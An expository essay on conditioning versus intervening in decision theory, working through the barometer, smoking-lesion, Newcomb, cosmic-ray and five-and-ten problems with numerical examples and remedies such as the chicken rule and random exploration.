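# Conditioning on an Action and Intervening on It: the Cliff, the Brain Lesion and Troll Bridge

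## Learning that an act happened and making it happen

Conditioning and intervening are two ways of working out what would follow from an action. Someone who conditions on an action supposes she has learned that it happened, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Someone who intervenes supposes that something from outside makes the action happen, so she keeps her beliefs about its usual causes unchanged and works out only its effects. The distinction comes from statistics and the philosophy of causation, and it is important in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants.

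Conditioning and intervening agree for many actions. Turning on a tap is evidence that water will run, because it makes the water run. The two methods disagree when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, a person who learned that she had walked off a cliff would have reason to suspect a brain lesion, although walking off a cliff does not cause the lesion.

### Conditional probability and common causes

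The conditional probability of A given B is the fraction of B's probability in which A holds as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero. Textbooks usually set that case aside, but it is a problem for an agent that is certain it will not perform some act.

Suppose that a storm comes on one day in five, so that P(storm) = 0.2. A barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and with probability 0.1 if not. Out of 100 typical days, then, 20 bring a storm, and the needle is low on 18 of those. The other 80 days stay calm, and the needle is low on 8 of them anyway. That makes 26 days with a low needle, 18 of which bring a storm:

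P(storm | low) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Seeing a low needle more than triples the probability of a storm. If the needle is not low, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

A drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, but the needle doesn't cause the storm. Philosophers call a factor like the drop in pressure a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits the barometer example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and uses it to show how two events can regularly occur together although neither causes the other. We can't tell this from the probabilities alone, because correlation has no direction. A low needle raises the probability of a storm, and a storm raises the probability that the needle was low.

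In his 1956 book on the direction of time, Hans Reichenbach described how two effects of a common cause typically carry no further information about each other once one knows the state of that cause. A forecaster who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the weather by looking at the barometer needle. In Reichenbach's term, the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm. He also held that whenever two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, some common cause screens them off from each other.

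### Cutting the arrows

If a child holds the needle down with her finger, the figure of 0.69 no longer applies, because it depends on the needle being low for the usual reason. If she holds it down on all 100 days, there will still be 20 storms, so the probability of a storm when someone forces the needle down is 0.2, the same as before she touched it.

Causal graphs make this distinction precise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The barometer's graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. Intervening on a node means cutting every arrow into it and setting its value directly. The rest of the graph stays the same, including the arrows out of the node, so its effects still follow.

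The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the operation with a gas grill. The gas knob and the igniter together determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone overrides the controls and sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays wherever it was. Randomized trials are meant to do the same thing. When a coin toss decides which patients take a drug, their education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so that influence cannot explain a difference in recovery.

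The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the result of an intervention with a "do": P(storm | do(low)), as against P(storm | low). The calculation takes one step. A graph breaks the joint probability of all the variables into a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the barometer,

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

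and intervening on the needle deletes the needle's own factor:

P(pressure, storm | do(needle = low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

The needle no longer appears on the right-hand side. Summing over the possible states of the pressure gives the unconditional probability of a storm, 0.2.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the do-operator has a meaning only once somebody has specified a graph. In the barometer example, if the true graph (absurdly) had a single arrow running from the needle to the storm, then forcing the needle down would raise the probability of a storm to 0.69. The table of frequencies would still show the same 100 days, with 26 low readings and 20 storms, and only the causal assumption would have changed. Conditioning requires no such assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire,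 and Rational Choice* lists this among the attractions of doing decision theory with conditional probabilities, since many philosophers have found causal influence obscure.

### "If I did" and "if I were to"

English grammar marks much the same difference. The standard examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from Ernest Adams, concern the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and it is false if Oswald acted alone. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, which we evaluate by adding a supposition to what we know about the actual world and working out what else must then be true. The second is a subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual, which is about how things would have gone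 had the supposition been true.

Schwarz's textbook gives an example in which the two kinds of supposition lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we suppose this indicatively, we still know that Hitler never used any, so we infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we suppose it subjunctively, we imagine how history would have gone from 1944 with the weapons in place, and we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

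The same thing happens with a person's own acts. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives the example of a Rolex. If I learn that I own one, I have good evidence that I am rich, because mostly rich people buy them. If I buy one, I become poorer by its price. For somebody who does not know how much money she has, supposing "if I did buy a Rolex" raises the probability that she is rich, while "if I were to buy a Rolex" lowers it.

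The word "counterfactual" can mislead here, because the supposed event need not be contrary to fact. A doctor may argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. A counterfactual claim concerns what would happen if the act were performed, whether or not anyone performs it.

An agent needs such claims. To choose one of three roads home for a reason, a driver needs some estimate of how long each would take, though she will drive only one of them tonight. Her estimates for the other two are about journeys that never happen, but she needs them because the road she takes is best only in comparison with the others. If she makes the comparison by conditioning, she must also give every road some probability of being the one she takes. Everitt and colleagues build this requirement into their model because their agent could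 not deliberate about an act it could not condition on.

Pearl uses "counterfactual" more narrowly than this, for questions about what would have happened, given a known result. Suppose a patient did not recover from a disease, and we do not know whether she had the drug. Would she have recovered if a doctor had treated her? Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she had the drug and more likely that her immune system is weak, and a good answer has to use both inferences. This complication mostly disappears for an agent that is still deciding. As long as its evidence includes no effects of the act it is considering, asking what would happen is the same as asking what an intervention will do.

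### Two formulas for expected utility

Decision theorists generally agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probability to use. In what follows, a is an act, e is an outcome, u(e) is its utility, and s is a hidden state of the world that the act does not influence but that may influence both the act and the outcome. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, s is bad air in the room, and looking at cat pictures is a means of procrastinating that may also be evidence of the bad air.

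Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome conditional on the act:

EDT: maximize Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

Causal decision theory (CDT), in the version built on causal graphs, treats the act as an intervention:

CDT: maximize Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The two formulas use the same utilities and the same probability of each outcome given the state and the act. They differ only in the last factor, which weights the hidden states. An evidential agent uses P(s | a), her belief about the state after learning that she did a, while a causal agent uses P(s), her belief before learning this. If the act is no evidence about the state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the formulas give the same values.

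The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives an example that uses the same numbers as the barometer example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. She cannot feel it, but on those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days, each probability is 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. She gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine.

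| | Probability of migraine | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, eats the banana | 0.65 | −12 |
| EDT, skips it | 0.12 | −2.4 |
| CDT, eats the banana | 0.26 | −4.2 |
| CDT, skips it | 0.26 | −5.2 |

An evidential Cheryl skips the banana because eating it would be evidence that she has a potassium deficiency. A causal Cheryl eats it and gains exactly one unit, the pleasure of the banana. The disagreement depends on the causal arrow from the deficiency to her breakfast. If she believed that her own deliberation had cut that arrow, both formulas would give her the causal figures.

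The evidential formula goes back to Jeffrey's work of 1965. Causal decision theory has several founders and versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do a, then s would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. They described the evidential quantity as an act's news value and the causal one as its efficacy in reaching the agent's goals. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided probabilities of conditionals. In their versions, the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to hypotheses about things she cannot influence (for Lewis, hypotheses about what depends on her act and how) and evaluates the act under each.

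Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed the version with cut arrows later, in 1994. Schwarz finds three problems with it and thinks that fixing them leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms had. The versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold, but Meek and Glymour's has the advantage of showing on a graph exactly which step removes the evidence.

### Newcomb's problem

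The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two formulas disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. If it predicted she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it predicted she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. She knows all of this and wants as much money as she can get.

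| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Schwarz's version, the predictor scanned the agent's brain the night before. The problem then has the same causal structure as the barometer example, because last night's brain state leads to the choice and, through the forecast, also determines what is in the box.

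An evidential agent takes one box. If she trusts the predictor to be right 95 per cent of the time, whichever way she chooses, one-boxing has a conditional expected value of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing has one of 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

A causal agent takes both boxes. Her choice does not alter what is in the opaque box, so she uses the same probability p that it contains the million, whichever act she is considering. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p and however accurate the predictor is.

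Philosophers have not settled which answer is right, and their arguments depend on cases where conditioning seems to serve an agent better. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favored taking both boxes, 21.3 per cent favored taking one, and nearly half chose neither answer.

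## Why stepping off a cliff would suggest a brain lesion

The cliff example needs only an act that is wildly out of character, not a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. A hiker on a cliff path wants to get home safely. If she learned that she had stepped off the edge, she would infer that she was seriously injured. She would also suspect that she had a brain lesion, because healthy people who want to get home hardly ever step off cliffs.

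How strongly she should suspect it depends on three numbers. Suppose that one hiker in 100,000 has a lesion of the relevant kind. A hiker with the lesion steps off with probability 0.1. A healthy hiker steps off with probability 1 in 10 million, perhaps because she misjudges the edge in fog. Out of 100 million hikers, then, 1,000 have the lesion, and 100 of those step off. The other 99,999,000 are healthy, and about 10 of them step off. About 110 hikers go over the edge in all, and 100 of them have a lesion:

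P(lesion | steps off) = (0.00001 × 0.1) / (0.00001 × 0.1 + 0.99999 × 0.0000001) ≈ 0.91

The news that she stepped off multiplies the probability of a lesion by about 91,000.

Now suppose that a gust of wind carries hikers over the edge, whatever the state of their brains. They suffer the same injuries, but only one in 100,000 of them has a lesion. The gust has the same role here as the child's finger on the barometer needle, and the probability of a lesion stays where it was:

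P(lesion | do(steps off)) = P(lesion) = 0.00001

To see why the first figure is so high, it helps to write the update in terms of odds, the ratio of the probability that she has the lesion to the probability that she is healthy:

odds of lesion after the act = odds before × P(act | lesion) / P(act | healthy)

For the cliff, the odds of a lesion before the step are 1 to 99,999, and the last ratio is 0.1 divided by 1 in 10 million, which is a million. The odds after the step are therefore about 10 to 1. An act can be rare without being evidence of a lesion. Hikers may hardly ever stop to recite the alphabet backwards, but if the lesion makes no difference to how often people do this, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Stepping off a cliff is strong evidence because people with the lesion do it far more often than healthy people.

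Conditioning still leads to the right choice here, which is not to step off. Suppose the fall has a utility of −1,000,000 and a lesion has a utility of −100,000. Stepping off is then worth about −1,090,900 and staying on the path about −0.9 under conditioning, compared with −1,000,001 and −1 under intervention. The hiker stays on the path either way, but conditioning distorts her reason. Intervention makes stepping off worse by exactly the disutility of the fall, while conditioning adds about 91,000 units for a lesion, even though her choice has no effect on whether she has one.

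The extra 91,000 does no harm because it counts against an act that was already terrible. A hiker also wouldn't ordinarily consult statistics about people who had stepped off cliffs. She would think about the height and the rocks, which are the same for a healthy hiker as for anyone else.

### When the out-of-character act is the better one

Conditioning leads to a mistake when healthy people avoid the act they ought to take. Suppose the path forks and both branches lead home, but the right branch is a little shorter and drier, which makes it worth 10 units more. One hiker in 1,000 has a lesion that lowers her utility by 1,000 units whichever branch she takes, and it always makes her go right. A healthy hiker goes right with probability q. Going right neither causes the lesion nor makes it worse.

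If q is 0.01, then out of 100,000 hikers there are 100 with the lesion, all of whom go right, and 99,900 healthy ones, of whom 999 go right. A hiker who learns that she went right therefore has a 100 in 1,099 chance of a lesion, or about 9 per cent. In general,

P(lesion | right) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999q)

expected utility of right, by conditioning = 10 − 1,000 × P(lesion | right)

Nobody with the lesion goes left, so going left is proof of health, and by conditioning it is worth 0. (If q is exactly 1, nobody at all goes left and the conditional probability is undefined, but the value is 0 for every q short of that.)

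| q | P(lesion given right) | Right, by conditioning | Right, by intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.099 | 0.01 | about 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | −81 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | −990 | 9 |

A hiker who conditions goes right if q is above roughly 0.099 and left if it is below. At that threshold, the probability of a lesion is 1 in 100, so the expected loss from a lesion equals the 10 units she gains from the better path.

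Intervening gives the same answer for every q. The chance of a lesion stays at 1 in 1,000 whichever branch she considers, which lowers the expected value of each branch by 1. Going right is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and going left is worth −1, so going right is better by 10.

An evidentialist might answer that when q is 0.01, the hikers who go right average −81, while the 98,901 who go left average 0. That is true, but the average for going right is lower only because it includes all the hikers with the lesion, who lose 990 each. Healthy hikers end up with 10 if they go right and 0 if they go left, and their choices don't affect how many hikers have the lesion.

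The mistake lowers the average payoff across the whole population. The average is 9 if all the healthy hikers go right, but −0.99 if they all go left, because the hikers with the lesion still go right and lose 990 each. The number of lesions is the same in both cases, so the healthy hikers who go left each give up 10 units and gain nothing.

### How avoidance and rarity reinforce each other

So far q has been a given number, but it depends on what healthy hikers choose, and their choice depends partly on what they think going right would indicate. Suppose they all reason by conditioning and revise their estimate of q as they watch one another. If q starts at 0.5, going right is worth 8, so more of them go right. Going right then becomes weaker evidence of a lesion, so its value rises towards 9, and eventually every healthy hiker goes right.

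If q starts at 0.05, going right is worth about −9.6, so fewer healthy hikers go right. When q has dropped to 0.01, the value is −81, and as q approaches 0, the value approaches −990. As fewer healthy hikers go right, doing so becomes stronger evidence of the lesion, which gives them more reason to avoid it. The process works because the lesion bypasses deliberation, so hikers with the lesion keep going right at the same rate however bad the path looks, and eventually they are the only ones who take it.

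At that point the healthy hikers correctly believe that everyone who goes right has a lesion, and counting more hikers will not contradict this. But they are mistaken to infer that they would have a lesion if they went right themselves. A healthy hiker who went right would disprove this, but none of them has a reason to try it.

We can work out how far the trap extends. If the better act gains b, the malfunction costs C and always produces the act, and its probability is p, then conditioning favors the worse act whenever

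q < (p / (1 − p)) × (C / b − 1)

With p = 0.001, C = 1,000 and b = 10, the threshold on the right-hand side is about 0.099. A more common or more harmful malfunction raises the threshold, and a bigger gain from the good act lowers it. There is no trap if the gain is at least as large as the harm from the malfunction.

The same arithmetic gives a different result when a rare act is a sign of something good. Suppose the right-hand branch is 10 units worse than the left, and the hikers who always take it have an unusually strong heart, worth 1,000 units, which nobody can detect in herself. Conditioning now makes the worse path attractive as long as few ordinary hikers use it. As more of them go right, taking that path becomes weaker evidence of a strong heart, and above a q of about 0.099 it stops being attractive. The error is therefore limited, with about a tenth of ordinary hikers settling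 on the worse path and losing 10 units each. When the hidden condition is bad, each healthy hiker who avoids the path makes taking it stronger evidence of the condition, so the error grows until no healthy hiker takes the better path.

This assumes that a hiker knows nothing about her own health beyond the general statistics. If a brain scan had shown no lesion, her probability of having one would be zero whether or not she stepped off the cliff, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. Some philosophers argue that an agent's knowledge of her own motives can also keep her choice from changing that probability. They usually develop this defense for a better-known case about smoking.

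### Cosmic rays

An artificial agent can malfunction too, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to argue against conditioning as a general method of choice. They wanted a procedure that could, in principle, identify the best available action from a description of an environment and the agent inside it. They begin with an agent whose program fixes its action in advance. An accurate description of the world then gives every other action a probability of zero, so the procedure cannot condition on those actions. They then consider whether making the agent uncertain about what it will do would solve the problem.

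In their counterexample, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action. It will take the best action only if cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, corrupt its memory. Every action now has nonzero probability, so every conditional expectation is defined. But when the agent conditions on taking the best action, it must also suppose that cosmic rays have corrupted it, in which case it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The agent counts this damage against the best action and may conclude that the inferior one is better.

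The agent's mistake is to treat the need for a reset as a consequence of choosing well, though there is nothing wrong with paying for one after a ray has struck. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined probabilities are not the root problem. Even when the conditional distribution exists, they write, it may contain "spurious correlations" about what could in fact cause the agent to take the action, which have no bearing on what would happen if it took it. The correlation between the needle and the storm is spurious in the same sense.

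An intervention cuts the arrow from the ray to the action, which removes the ray from the comparison. Soares and Fallenstein do not think this settles the matter, because a causal graph represents the action as a single node, while in a real machine the action arises from many transistors. Somebody has to decide where the machinery stops and the action starts. In their example, a machine may overheat, and some actions require more computation than others. The heat is a real effect of choosing those actions, so the agent should take it into account. A graph that omits the transistors removes the misleading inference about the ray, but it may also remove the heat.

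### One dollar or a hundred

Soares and Fallenstein's example has no figures. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with dollar amounts, called the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent must take either $1 or $100. With a vanishingly small probability, a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must go to a hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up.

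The paper introduces the problem as a reply to a defense of EDT. An evidential agent named Eve, who is certain that she will take $1, cannot condition on taking $100, so she takes the $1. Defenders say that no real agent is completely certain of her own choice, and that Eve should at least allow for a ray striking her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares grant her that uncertainty, but she still takes the $1. If she believes that she almost always takes $1, she must also believe that she takes $100 only when a ray has struck her, so taking the $100 looks like a net loss of $900. She is right about this, because she takes the $100 only when struck and then does end up $900 worse off.

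People who favor EDT also worry about difficulties of this kind. Christiano (2018) argues for EDT, but says in *EDT vs CDT 2* that an important argument for CDT is that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible.

Eve's trouble depends on what she expects of herself at the start. Suppose she believes instead that she almost always takes $100. By the same reasoning, she would then take $1 only after a ray had struck, so the $1 comes with a check-up:

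| What Eve expects to take | Value of $100, by conditioning | Value of $1, by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always $1 | −$900 | $1 |
| Almost always $100 | $100 | −$999 |

Both expectations are self-confirming, as both extremes of q were on the forked path. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify which expectation Eve has when they state the problem, and they get the bad result by assuming she has the first.

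That supposition is quite strong. If a ray strikes once in a million choices, the formula for the trap, with a gain of $99 and a cost of $1,000, gives a threshold of about nine in a million. Eve takes the $1 only if she started out more than 99.999 per cent sure that, without a ray, she would take it. It is hard to see how an agent who prefers $100 to $1 would come to be that sure. So the example shows only that an agent who somehow acquires the bad expectation cannot reason her way out of it by conditioning, not that conditioning will lead a sensible agent to take the smaller sum. The forked path requires a much less extreme initial expectation, because the lesion is a thousand times more common than the ray and its harm is larger relative to the gain.

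A causal agent takes the $100 whatever she expects of herself. She gives a ray strike the same tiny probability p whichever sum she considers, so the $100 has a value of 100 − 1,000p and the $1 has a value of 1 − 1,000p, a difference of $99. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone warning her that, as a matter of statistical accident, she takes the $100 only after a ray strikes. She ignores the warning and takes the $100, which makes the warning false. An agent who follows their own proposal, functional decision theory, does the same. That theory tells her to choose as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her decision procedure computes. Taking the $100 once would break the loop for Eve too, but her reasoning keeps her from taking it.

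Eve's statistics are at least accurate in the cosmic-ray problem, which is an advantage over the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that in the smoking lesion, the correlation she fears would disappear in a population of agents who reasoned as she does.

### Could a ray strike whichever sum she intends to take?

The cosmic-ray problem has an obvious weak spot. A ray makes Eve do the opposite of what she would have done, so it can strike when she means to take $100 as easily as when she means to take $1. Why should she connect it with the $100 at all? A 2018 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, raises this objection. It interprets "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise" as trying to take one sum and ending up with the other. A ray then has the same probability p whichever sum she tries for:

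| | No ray | Ray | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries for $100 | $100 | $1 − $1,000 = −$999 | 100 − 1,099p |
| Tries for $1 | $1 | $100 − $1,000 = −$900 | 1 − 901p |

The difference is 99 − 198p, so trying for $100 is better whenever p is below one half. The expected cost of the check-up is 1,000p on either row, so it does not affect the comparison. Even if the hospital's fee varied slightly with the sum she ended up with, that variation would affect the comparison only in proportion to p.

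*Decisions are not about changing the world* holds that making a decision is only discovering which possible world one lives in. This is close to the evidential view of an act as a piece of news, so the post's argument is not causal. The post reaches a different answer from Eve's because it conditions on what she tried to do, while Eve conditions on which sum she took. One reason to favour this change is that an agent has more direct control over what she tries to do than over what her hand ends up doing, so attempts are a natural choice for the options she compares.

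The same move works on the forked path if the lesion interferes only with the hiker's legs, so that a hiker with the lesion who tries to go left walks right instead. Trying to go right is then no evidence of a lesion and is worth 9 for every q. Trying to go left is worth −0.99, because one time in a thousand she has the lesion and ends up on the right-hand path anyway. These are the averages for the two populations of hikers above, and an evidential hiker who compares them takes the better path.

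But a malfunction may also affect what the agent tries to do. Consider a program that computes a value for each sum, stores the values in memory, picks the sum with the larger value and signals a robot arm to take it. A ray might flip a bit in the signal to the arm, so that the program tries for one sum and receives the other, as the objection assumes. Or the ray might flip a bit in the stored value of the $100, causing a program that would otherwise have picked $1 to try for $100. If the program almost always tries for $1 when nothing has gone wrong, then trying for $100 is as strong a sign of damage as taking $100 was, and the $900 loss returns.

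The wording of the problem allows a lesion to change either the agent's decision or only her movements. A ray that strikes Eve's brain "at a key moment" could do either. On the forked path, if a lesion makes its bearer suddenly eager to take the right-hand branch, *trying* to go right is worth −81 when q is 0.01, the same as going right was. The cliff example is more natural if the lesion changes the decision. We would suspect a lesion in someone who calmly decided to step off the edge at least as much as in someone whose legs carried her over against her will.

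A defender of the objection could condition on whatever came before the attempt, such as the thoughts that led to it. That helps only if the malfunction occurs after those thoughts, and a lesion present since birth precedes them all. So the objection succeeds when the malfunction occurs between the attempt and the act and its probability does not depend on the attempt. When the malfunction can influence the attempt, an agent who conditions needs further evidence about what caused her attempt, or she will take her own good idea as evidence of the malfunction.

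## Acts the agent never or almost never takes

The hiker at the fork knew exactly how often healthy people went right and how many hikers had a lesion. Agents usually have to estimate such figures, and their estimates get worse as the act gets rarer. A conditional probability is a ratio, and dividing by the small probability of a rare act magnifies any error in the numerator.

Suppose an act succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent knows how often it takes the act, but its estimate of how often it takes the act and succeeds is too low by 0.001.

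| Probability of the act | True probability of act and success | Estimate | Estimated chance of success, given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 0.002 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

The same small error has almost no effect in the first row, but in the last row it makes a good act look poor. The post *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem about optimal estimators that has the same consequence.

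When the probability of the act is zero, the ratio that defines the conditional probability is 0/0. The agent can then give the conditional probability any value without contradicting its other beliefs. It may believe that the act would be disastrous, and if that belief is why it never takes the act, nothing it observes will correct the belief.

The deterministic agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe is in this position with every act but one. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent with limited computing power can still have this problem, because it may work out what its own program will do even if it cannot work out every logical truth.

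### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

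If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

The reason lies in how formal logic treats the word "if". An "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any such sentence with a false first part counts as true. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent does its proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, which can also describe what programs do. The argument then runs as follows:

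1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent's search finds that proof, or another one that favors the $5, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half of S true. It does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can establish this itself, because the first three steps only trace what two short programs do.
5. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", PA also proves S.
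6. So PA does prove S, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical mistake. Its conclusion is true because the agent does not take the $10, and anything follows from a false supposition. The agent goes wrong by treating this kind of "if" as a guide to what would happen if it took the $10. Intervening gives the right answer, because if we set the agent's output to $10 and run the environment's program, it pays $10.

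The wiki entry *5-and-10* (2026) gives an informal version. An agent reasons that it always maximizes money, so if it chose the $5, $5 would have to be more than $10, and therefore it should choose the $5. The agent keeps its belief that it chooses well and gives up its belief about what the bills are worth.

The program treats the two bills differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a more even-handed agent that accepts any proof about what both bills bring and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if the environment is replaced with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyze, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

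Uncertainty about the environment often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about the case where it does. Uncertainty about its own hardware makes the conditional probability well defined, but then the agent may evaluate taking the $10 by imagining a damaged version of itself, as Eve did with the cosmic ray.

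People have no trouble taking the $10, even though they know they will. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say they would have to be blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this absurd answer is harmless because it is about the worse bill. The formal agent has equally absurd beliefs about the better bill.

### The chicken rule

One remedy, the chicken rule, makes such proofs impossible. The agent's program starts by checking whether it can prove that the agent will not take some act, and if it can, the agent takes that act immediately. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it. PA could also prove that the agent takes it, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the agent never has to act on the rule.

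The rule blocks the spurious proof at step 2. Given a proof of S, the agent takes the $5 only if the chicken rule has not already made it take the $10. PA can't exclude that possibility. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the agent will not take the $10, so to exclude it PA would have to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do this if it is consistent. (The argument is cleanest for an idealized agent that can check every proof.)

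The agent now takes the $10, but it still has to reason about taking the $5. It can do so only because PA doesn't rule out that the chicken rule will make it take the $5, which would happen only if PA were inconsistent. So when the agent considers "if I take the $5", it is considering a situation in which PA is inconsistent. In this problem the bill is still worth $5 in that situation, so the agent's estimate is correct. The estimate would be wrong in an environment that behaved differently when PA was inconsistent.

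The rule does not carry over easily to agents that know exact probabilities. Suppose a program takes an act if and only if the probability that it takes the act is exactly zero. No probability is accurate for this program. If the probability is zero, the program takes the act, so the probability should have been 1. If the probability is above zero, the program does not take the act, so the probability should have been zero. The rule works for agents that use proofs because PA leaves some truths unproved, which can include what the agent will do.

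### Random exploration

The same trap exists for agents that learn probabilities. The usual example is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. It works like a betting market in which the prices are the probabilities and the traders are simple betting strategies. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

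Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to face the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, each time taking the bill with the higher conditional expected value. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the $10 will be worthless if the agent takes it. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The trader's money pushes the conditional value of the $10 down to almost nothing, so the agent takes the $5 and the trader gets its stake back. The trader can then place the same bet in every later round.

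Exploration breaks this pattern because the agent takes each act with a small probability ε, whatever its estimates are. It therefore occasionally takes the $10, and the trader loses money. After enough losses, the trader can no longer move the price. Other traders then bring the estimate close to the truth, and the agent takes the $10 except when exploring.

Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant warn that otherwise it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action when it is too sure what it will do. This is the chicken rule with a high probability in place of a proof, but here the agent does sometimes take the other action. A comment on the post *What would I do* says a logical inductor has to accept these actual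 failures to prevent spurious counterfactuals.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent facing a choice only once can still learn from other agents' exploration, because a logical inductor learns mostly from simpler agents of the same kind. A large agent can simulate smaller ones facing the same two bills, and some of those agents will have explored.

### Trembling hands and conditional oracles

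Game theorists encountered untested beliefs of this kind much earlier. In one example, a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the incumbent can respond to entry by sharing the market or starting a price war. If they share, each gets 4, and if they fight, each loses 1. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent keeps 10. The incumbent threatens a price war, so the firm stays out. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, since the incumbent never has to carry out its threat.

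Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that an equilibrium should survive small mistakes, which he pictured as a player's hand trembling and making an unintended move. For games played in stages, the definition given in Ganzfried (2022) requires every action to have a nonzero probability at every point where a player might have to choose. If the firm enters by mistake one time in a hundred, planning a price war leaves the company 0.05 worse off on average than planning to share. The company therefore plans to share, and the firm, which can foresee this, enters on purpose.

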